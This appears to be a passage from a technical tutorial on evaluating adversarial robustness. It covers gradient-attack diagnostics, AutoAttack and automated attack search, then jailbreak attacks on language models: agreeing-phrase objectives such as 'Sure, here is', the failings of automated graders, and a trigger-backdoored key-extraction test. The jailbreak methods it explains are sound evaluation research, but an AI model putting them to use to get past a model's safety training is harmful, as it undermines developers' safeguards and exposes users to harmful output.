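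2. Does a very small step along the gradient raise the objective by about the predicted amount? If not, the gradient is noisy or is valid only over a tiny distance.
3. Does the objective rise during the real attack? If only the very small steps raise it, the attack's steps are too large.
4. Is the objective still rising at the end? If so, the attack needs more steps.
5. Does the objective rise and level off without causing errors? If so, the objective itself is the main suspect.

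When PGD takes signed steps, the predicted rise in the objective is the step size times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If that sum is 5 and the step size is 0.01, the objective should rise by about 0.05.

When an objective levels off without any misclassification, the search may also be stuck at a local maximum. The tester can check this for any objective by comparing the search's final value with the value at an adversarial example from another attack, as suggested earlier for cross-entropy. If the adversarial example has the higher value, the search stopped short of the maximum; otherwise, the objective fails to rank that misclassified input above a correctly classified one. When no attack has succeeded within epsilon, the tester can raise epsilon until one does and make the comparison at that larger limit.

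Two further checks are worth running whatever the log shows. First, doubling the steps and adding restarts should barely change the result. Second, an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, because it can replace the whole image. If it fails, the attack is faulty, however good the defence is. Failure at a very large epsilon is a similar warning. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of the generative classifier's evaluation partly because its attacks left some accuracy on MNIST even at an epsilon of 0.5.

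### Six automatic checks

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned much of this procedure into code. They define six checks, each with a suggested repair:

| Check | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component's slope (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random points (EOT) |
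| Silent success | The last image fails, although an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Attack all the components |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

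Before the main attack, the tester uses ten images to check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either fault would make a full run pointless. After the run, the tester checks every image for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these explains why, the tester tries the unconstrained attack on ten images.

For an attack that maximises its objective, the test for incomplete optimisation amounts to

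$$D = \frac{B_n - B_{n-10}}{B_n - B_0}$$

where B_t is the best value found up to step t and n is the number of steps. Suppose the best value rises from −10 to −2 over 100 steps and was −2.4 after 90. D is then 0.4/8, or 5%, so the attack needs more steps. A search that never moves doesn't trigger this check, because its curve is flat from the start. That is presumably why the original attack on defensive distillation passed it, although the gradients were zero.

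The instability check has a weakness too. It divides by the loss at the image, so a trivial change looks large when a margin loss is close to zero. For example, a change from −0.01 to −0.012 counts as 20%.

Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table shows which checks the original attacks triggered and the robust accuracy before and after the repairs.

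| Defence | Checks triggered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
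| One check of the detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Classifier with a "reject" class | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

For the diverse ensemble, the paper's text refers to the transfer check, but its table and definitions point to incomplete optimisation. The last row includes a fault in the objective, which sometimes let the search get stuck in the "reject" class. The repaired attack had to avoid that class as well as run for longer.

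These results show that the checks can catch known mistakes. They provide little evidence about how often the checks raise false alarms, because Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences knowing that the original evaluations were wrong. Two sound evaluations triggered no checks. But when the researchers attacked six more recent models with Auto-PGD, the unconstrained attack failed on some images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable.

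That verdict looks too harsh for most of the six. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, ran a broad search for stronger attacks on what appear to be four of these models. On three of them, the unconstrained attack had failed on three or four images out of ten, and the search changed AutoAttack's result by at most 0.03 points. On the fourth, a defence by Stutz and colleagues, the unconstrained attack had failed on all ten, and the search cut robust accuracy from 77.64% to 26.87%. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within epsilon, so a few unconstrained failures are weaker evidence of a fault than failure on all ten images.

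### k-winners-take-all

Most networks use a continuous activation function. The k-winners-take-all defence, by Xiao and colleagues, uses one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output can jump. If a layer outputs 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 1.00 and k is 2, the next layer receives 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the photograph raises the third output to 2.02, the next layer receives 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0. Xiao and colleagues introduced these jumps to make the gradient useless to an attacker.

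They claimed 13.1% robust accuracy with this function for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, with epsilon at 8/255. Their attacks used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. They also tried adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, which they described as the strongest kind of attack without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, noting that even the best such attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't normally refute a claim of 50% robustness or less.

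Increasing PGD from 40 steps to 400 was not enough. The cross-entropy fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit along a random direction, for input changes of up to 0.1%. The gap stayed roughly constant between repeated jumps. The gradient gave the slope of each flat stretch but did not capture the jumps, which made up most of the change.

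So they kept cross-entropy and changed how they estimated its slope. At each step, they averaged over 20,000 random points around the image, with a standard deviation equal to epsilon. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% on the ordinary network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives far better protection, so the defence had made it worse.

Anyone repeating this attack has to choose between averaging gradients and averaging differences in the loss. The formula in the paper averages gradients, but the text describes an estimate from differences in the loss, and Yao and colleagues identify the attack as NES, a method that uses only loss values. Suppose a loss slopes down at a rate of 2 but jumps up by 1 every tenth of a unit. Over a whole unit it rises by 8, yet its gradient is −2 everywhere between the jumps, so averaging gradients also gives −2. Comparing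 the loss at two distant points gives the right direction. In a real network, the gradients on different stretches between jumps may still contain useful information. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 points with EOT and reduced accuracy to 9%, although they may have used a different version of the network.

### The diverse ensemble

An ensemble defence from 2019, also by Pang and colleagues, averages the probabilities from several networks. A term in the training loss encourages the networks to spread their wrong-class probabilities differently, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others.

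Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this design that would mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work. But two published results were odd. With epsilon at 0.02, the ensemble's accuracy was 30.4%, better than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. PGD was also weaker when it started at a random point than at the original image.

The settings probably explain the second oddity. The attack took ten steps of epsilon/10, so each colour value could move by at most epsilon. A value that starts at the original image can just reach either end of the allowed range, but one that starts at random near −epsilon can get only about halfway to +epsilon.

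Tramèr and colleagues attacked the strongest version of the ensemble, with epsilon at 0.01, by making these changes one after another:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

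Going beyond 250 steps made no difference. A tester who stopped there would have had a converged attack but a result still 10 points too high. Restarts lowered the result a little further, but the last images needed a different kind of search. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, well outside epsilon, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. PGD starts near the original and moves outwards, so the two attacks can get stuck in different places.

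The objective did not cause this failure either. Croce and Hein attacked the ensemble with ordinary cross-entropy and Auto-PGD's automatic step sizes, which reduced its accuracy to 0.18% at an epsilon of 0.02.

### Counting every success

An attack can find an adversarial example and then lose it at a later step. If the loss is jagged, as it is for k-winners-take-all, the very next step may bring back the correct label. If the defense includes a detector, the image may pass at step 30 and be rejected at step 100 because PGD has made the classifier too confident. The attack should therefore test the success criterion at every step and keep any image that meets it.

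Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. The original attack on k-winners-take-all discarded successes on 23% of the images this way.

Random defences need extra care because checking at every step gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake that the attack didn't cause. If a classifier mislabels any image 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 100 checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The tester should run the classifier several more times on each image the attack keeps and report how often the classifier is wrong. Croce and Hein, for example, average over five runs.

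The tester should also combine results across objectives, counting an image as broken if any objective breaks it. On a bilateral adversarial training model, targeted DLR left 33.61% accuracy and another attack left 31.19%, but only 29.35% of the images survived every attack in the set. Results can differ much more between objectives when the defense includes a detector. On the detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues, Auto-PGD left 68% accuracy with DLR and 3% with cross-entropy.

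### AutoAttack as a standard test

AutoAttack applies this rule to four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, with 100 steps for each of nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

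Auto-PGD also automates part of the diagnosis. At set points during the run, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

Croce and Hein's results for k-winners-take-all and the diverse ensemble show why they included such different attacks. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left:

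| | k-winners-take-all, epsilon 0.031 | Diverse ensemble, epsilon 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' own evaluation | 52.4% | 30.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 0.18% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% | 0.01% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 0.06% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 88.55% |
| All four combined | 18.50% | 0.00% |

On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack was the strongest attack and FAB broke no images. On the ensemble, FAB broke nearly every image, while Square Attack was nearly useless. When a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack beats the gradient-based ones, it is a sign of gradient masking. RobustBench later added a warning for this case, and AutoAttack's code now warns about randomness and zero gradients.

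In the 2020 tests, AutoAttack measured accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure on 13 of the 49 non-random models, and more than 30 points below on eight. On the one model where it did not lower the figure, its result was 0.03 points higher than that of the designers' own attack, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. Many researchers have since run AutoAttack on their own defences before publishing, so for many of these defences, running it again can no longer reveal a lower accuracy than the published one.

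AutoAttack remains a common standard test. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers regarded it as the most reliable one, and RobustBench still listed results under it in April 2026. It also requires a lot of computation, with up to 1,900 gradient steps per image in addition to the queries. Gao and colleagues found that it took 65 to 100 times as much computation as 20-step PGD, depending on the version.

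Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for a new defence and never claimed that it was sufficient. They found that it left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% accuracy, while ten runs of Square Attack with 10,000 queries each left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero. Against the dummy-class defence from 2026, AutoAttack left about twice as much accuracy as an attack designed for that defence. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to reject a claim of robustness. High accuracy is convincing evidence of robustness for a variant of adversarial training, but much weaker evidence for a defence with a new mechanism.

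### How much of the work a program can do

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with existing techniques, though they ruled out automating adaptive attacks. If the parts of a good attack already exist, a program could search through combinations of them.

Yao and colleagues built such a program, called Adaptive AutoAttack. It first makes the network easier to attack, either by removing layers or by replacing their slopes with BPDA. It then tries combinations of search method, settings and loss. The losses can be targeted or untargeted, can use logits or probabilities, and include logit matching. The program tests 64 combinations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. It then looks for another attack to use on the images on which the first one failed. An adversarial example counts only if the original network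 misclassifies it.

Compared with AutoAttack, the search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten of 24 models. On the other 14, the results were about the same, and the attacks it found typically ran twice as fast. On five leading adversarially trained models, it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 points. The gains came from defences with detectors, randomness or masked gradients. In three cases, Yao and colleagues could compare it with attacks that experts had designed by hand:

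| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

For k-winners-take-all, they removed NES from the program's options to see whether it could find another successful attack, and it did. (AutoAttack's 5.40% is far below the 18.50% that Croce and Hein measured, so the two teams probably used different networks or settings.) On the detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues, the program found a weak attack that avoided detection by not making the classifier overconfident. It did not discover the search along a line between two images, because its options included nothing similar.

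The claim that automation is impossible was too strong even in 2021, at least for attacks that recombine known parts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the program still depended on people to add new parts. Loss functions were only one source of its strength. When they removed the choice of loss from the search, the program's score fell by an average of 3% on the first group of models. Cross-entropy also appeared less often in the winning attacks than DLR or a margin-style loss.

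Language-model agents could in principle supply the missing ideas, since they can read a defence's paper and code. The early-2025 agents in AutoAdvExBench broke at most 21% of its 51 real defence implementations. Carlini and colleagues found that giving the agents a paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not significantly improve their results, which suggests that working with messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Automated attacks are also useful elsewhere in security. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences for language-model agents, reports that attacks optimised for each defence often succeed where fixed ones fail.

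### What to report

A reader can judge a robustness figure only by knowing what the attack tried. A useful report states:

- the success criterion, including any detector's threshold and false-alarm rate, and how many times the tester ran a random defence on each image;
- the exact formula of each objective, and whether it used logits or probabilities;
- the objectives that the tester tried and dropped, with the accuracy each one left;
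- the number of steps, restarts, targets, random draws and queries, the step size, and the total computing time;
- the result for each objective and for all of them combined.

For 1,000 test images, of which the classifier labels 850 correctly before any attack, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Objective and search | Images still correct | Images that only this attack broke |
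|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 100 steps | 520 | 4 |
| Logit difference, nine targets of 100 steps each | 480 | 40 |
| Margin loss, 5,000 queries without gradients | 560 | 2 |
| All combined | 474 | |

The robust accuracy is 47.4%. The last column shows that the cross-entropy and query attacks added little to the targeted one, so another similar attack probably wouldn't add much either. If each attack had broken 40 images that the others missed, a fourth would probably have found more. With only 100 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be about 5 points, so a difference of 3 points between two defences could easily be due to chance.

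The report should include computing time because it can change the conclusion. Yao and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with epsilon at 4/255. Under their usual limit of three seconds per image for each attack, the network's accuracy was 63.56%. With a limit of 30 seconds, the same program reduced accuracy to 17.70%, and the resulting attack took 2,280 minutes to run instead of 100.

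Papers most often leave out the objectives that failed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this omission contributed to the weak evaluations they found, because earlier papers had presented only the final, successful attack, which designers then reused on defences it didn't fit. Reporting a failed attempt also helps the next tester, who would know to try a different objective after reading "Cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities levelled off after 60 steps and left 40%", but to run the same attack for longer after reading "cross-entropy was still rising after 100 steps".

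## Choosing an objective for attacks on language models

A line of code can check whether an image classifier's label is wrong. A language model outputs text instead of a label, and the usual test of an attack is whether it makes the model answer a request that the developer trained it to refuse. Such an attack, called a jailbreak, succeeds if the answer is harmful and also useful to the attacker, and someone has to judge both. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that harm has no formal definition, so no loss function can express it.

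The judgement has no simple gradient either. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and the grader, a person or a program, judges the finished text. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the text and the judgement unchanged, so the judgement gives the search no more guidance than the 0-1 error does.

### The agreeing phrase

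Most of the leading automated attacks use a substitute. The attacker picks a phrase with which an obliging model might begin, such as "Sure, here is", and looks for a prompt that makes this opening likely. If the phrase consists of tokens a₁ to a_m and the prompt is x, the attack maximises

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

This is cross-entropy again, with the sign reversed. The model can compute the whole sum in one pass without writing a reply, and the sum has gradients. Attackers hope that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to answer.

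It may not. Take a harmless case, a quiz assistant that its developer has trained to keep the answer to a crossword clue secret:

| Reply | Opens with the phrase | Gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is the answer. Actually, I have to keep that secret." | yes | no |
| "Sure, here is the answer: it is a word that fits the clue." | yes | no |
| "Seven across is HERON." | no | yes |

The chance of success therefore has two parts. If a is the probability of the phrase, s₁ the chance of a real answer after it, and s₀ the chance after any other opening, then

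$$P(\text{success}) = a\,s_1 + (1 - a)\,s_0$$

The attack raises only a. With these invented numbers, it picks the wrong prompt:

| | a | s₁ | s₀ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 4.5% |
| Prompt B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 59% |

So the objective is not consistent in the sense used for classifiers. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes the first kind of mismatch, in which the model "recovers" after the phrase and continues safely. Many prompts produce the phrase, and whether the model recovers depends on which one the search finds.

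### A phrase that suits some models better than others

The second kind of mismatch makes comparisons between models unfair. If a model normally agrees with different wording, the attack has to force an opening that the model would rarely use, and the model looks more robust than it is. Beyer and colleagues tested this with a harmless request for a blog post about a programming library. They measured how unlikely an opening of the "Sure, here's" type was for each model. The results varied widely, and the opening was extremely unlikely for several models with extra safety training. Those models had no reason to refuse a blog post, and Beyer and colleagues suspect that they had learned to avoid the phrase itself because the training data contained similar openings.

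A defence can therefore make the objective harder to achieve without making the model much safer. R2D2, a model trained against attacks that aim for a fixed phrase, resists other attacks of that type fairly well. But it remains vulnerable to an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request and relies much less on the phrase.

Even an invisible character in the target phrase can change how often an attack succeeds. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, begins every reply with a whitespace token. After 250 steps, a standard attack succeeded on 63% of 100 requests when the target phrase omitted this token and on 91% when it included it. A tester who saw only the first figure could easily have attributed the lower success rate to the model's safety training.

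Even with a corrected phrase, the search is hard because text changes in whole tokens, so an attack can't take small steps along a gradient as PGD does. Rando and colleagues call the agreeing phrase a "toy" objective and note that good attacks are hard to find even for that. They also note that people still outperform automated methods at finding the worst inputs. When an attack on a language model fails, the objective, the search, or both may therefore be at fault.

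### Graders as the success criterion

Early evaluations counted any reply without a stock refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that this criterion works badly. They collected 1,361 replies from four models, using 17 attack methods, and had five people rate how fully each reply served the attacker. They compared the median rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, with automated graders' scores.

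| Grader | Average overstatement | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies rated above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, written rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

The last column compares how the grader and the people ranked the attack methods on one of the models, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The search for refusal phrases tended to rank the worse attacks higher. StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues built, asks a language model for three judgements and combines them:

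$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two run from 0 to 1. The empty crossword reply doesn't refuse, but it might get 0 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, which gives a score of 0.25.

Souly and colleagues tested 37 attack methods on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. In both tests, the methods that best prevented refusals tended to make the answers worse, though there were exceptions. This explains the negative correlation. It also matters for the agreeing phrase, because an objective that measures only willingness can easily favour prompts that make the model answer willingly but uselessly.

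### Scoring whole replies

The obvious remedy is to optimise the grade itself. If g(y) is the grade of a reply y, the attack maximises the average grade over the replies that the model might write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[\,g(y)\,]$$

With a perfect pass-or-fail grader, this equals the chance of success. It scores all three crossword replies correctly and would lead us to choose prompt B.

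But the attack can only estimate this average by sampling replies. Suppose 1% of the replies to a prompt would succeed. Ten samples will contain no success 90% of the time, and the search then gives this prompt the same score as one that never succeeds. The probability of the agreeing phrase has no sampling noise. A grader that gives partial credit helps, as long as the credit rises as replies get closer to a real answer.

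Evaluating whole replies also takes more computation per candidate prompt. Beyer and colleagues put a standard phrase-based attack, GCG, at 256,000 forward passes through the model per request. If each of those passes became a 500-token reply, the total would be 128 million passes, before any grading. In practice, attacks that use whole replies try far fewer prompts, so they don't necessarily take more computation overall. One that Beyer and colleagues describe makes at most 60 attempts, or about 60,000 passes including those of the model that writes the prompts.

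The more serious problem is that the search now maximises the grader's score, even where that score is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with 6,642 human-labelled replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, four widely used graders averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). The human labellers also did not find the replies more harmful as the attacks progressed.

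One of the attacks used a grader's feedback in its objective. Among the replies this attack got from one Llama model, a grader called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one only 48% of the time. The figure was 64% for the phrase-based attack that this one extends. The drop is consistent with the search having found ways to exploit graders' mistakes, but the evidence comes from a single grader and a single model.

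"Coin flip" overstates how bad graders are in general. People labelled only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. The four graders were also open models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

But an attack's reported success depends on the flagged replies, and people judged only 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) The labels were also lenient, since an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The earlier StrongREJECT results look much better partly because, judging by the published averages, people had given about three quarters of those replies a score of zero, and the grader was accurate on these. Its average error on the rest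 was about 0.2.

### How grader errors distort comparisons

A grader's mistakes can inflate an attack's success rate even when the grader isn't part of the attack's objective. If the attack produces many replies to a request and counts as successful when the grader accepts any of them, each extra reply adds another chance of a false alarm. The same thing happens when a tester checks a random defence at every step of an attack.

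*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack that sampled 392 replies per request. Its designers reported success on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for a rival attack that sampled only one. These figures would measure different things even with a perfect grader. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests from another study, and the grader counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 attacks in that study had reached 88%, with a somewhat different grader. Many of the 160 requests were innocuous, so neither figure is a good measure of danger.

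*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved a many-sample attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough because it doesn't account for an attack getting several flagged replies to the same request. If ten replies are flagged and each has a 20% chance of being harmful, the correction multiplies by 20%. The chance that at least one is harmful would be 89% if the errors were independent, though they probably aren't. The correction also ignores harmful replies that the grader missed.

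Grader errors can make two equally safe models look different as well. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1 - \alpha)$$

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags. In their example, α is 50% for both models and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 for one model and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. Checking a grader's overall accuracy is therefore not enough.

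Beyer and colleagues found a likely case of grader error in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated grader scored o1 as resisting about 87.5% of attacks and Claude as resisting 79%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human graders put the rates at 92% and 90%, a difference well within chance. Beyer and colleagues also ran two common graders on 5.27 million replies. The gap between the attack success rates the two graders measured varied by attack and by model, reaching about 25 percentage points in some cases.

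Combining several graders only partly corrects their errors. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as graders and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Panels of graders agreed better with people but were still sensitive to wording. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results, with graders that were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence which filters replies with a model similar to the grader may score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies as the grader.

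The attack can still use an imperfect grader to choose its steps, but something other than that grader has to confirm the result. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, which takes little effort compared with the attack.

### Simpler objectives or closer ones

Researchers disagree about what to do next. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) propose removing the grader from much academic work. They suggest narrow tests that a program can check, such as whether a model uses a slur. They also suggest comparing attacks by how much they raise a fixed objective, such as the probability of an agreeing phrase. Beyer and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, call fixed phrases poor proxies and want attacks to optimise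 more directly for success, but they concede that a fully consistent loss may not be achievable for text.

The two proposals suit different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Phrase probability is enough for comparing how well two search methods maximise a given function on a given model, and a grader would only add noise. But phrase probability is a bad way to rank models, because some models give the same phrase a higher probability to begin with. It also can't show that an attack obtains harmful answers.

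Schwinn and colleagues also propose a test that avoids most of these problems. A developer trains a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and the attacker tries to extract the key. Success is an exact match, so nobody has to judge the reply. A working prompt is certain to exist, so a failed attack means the attacker missed it. Image testers get that assurance by removing the limit on how much an attack can change the image, but attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt.

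The weakness of this test, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is far from real misuse. Deployed systems surround the model with filters and monitoring, and a better key-finding algorithm may do little against those. People experimenting with ordinary language have also found some important weaknesses that the automated attacks of the time missed. Rando and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Small changes to images were already a simple, measurable problem, and it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.
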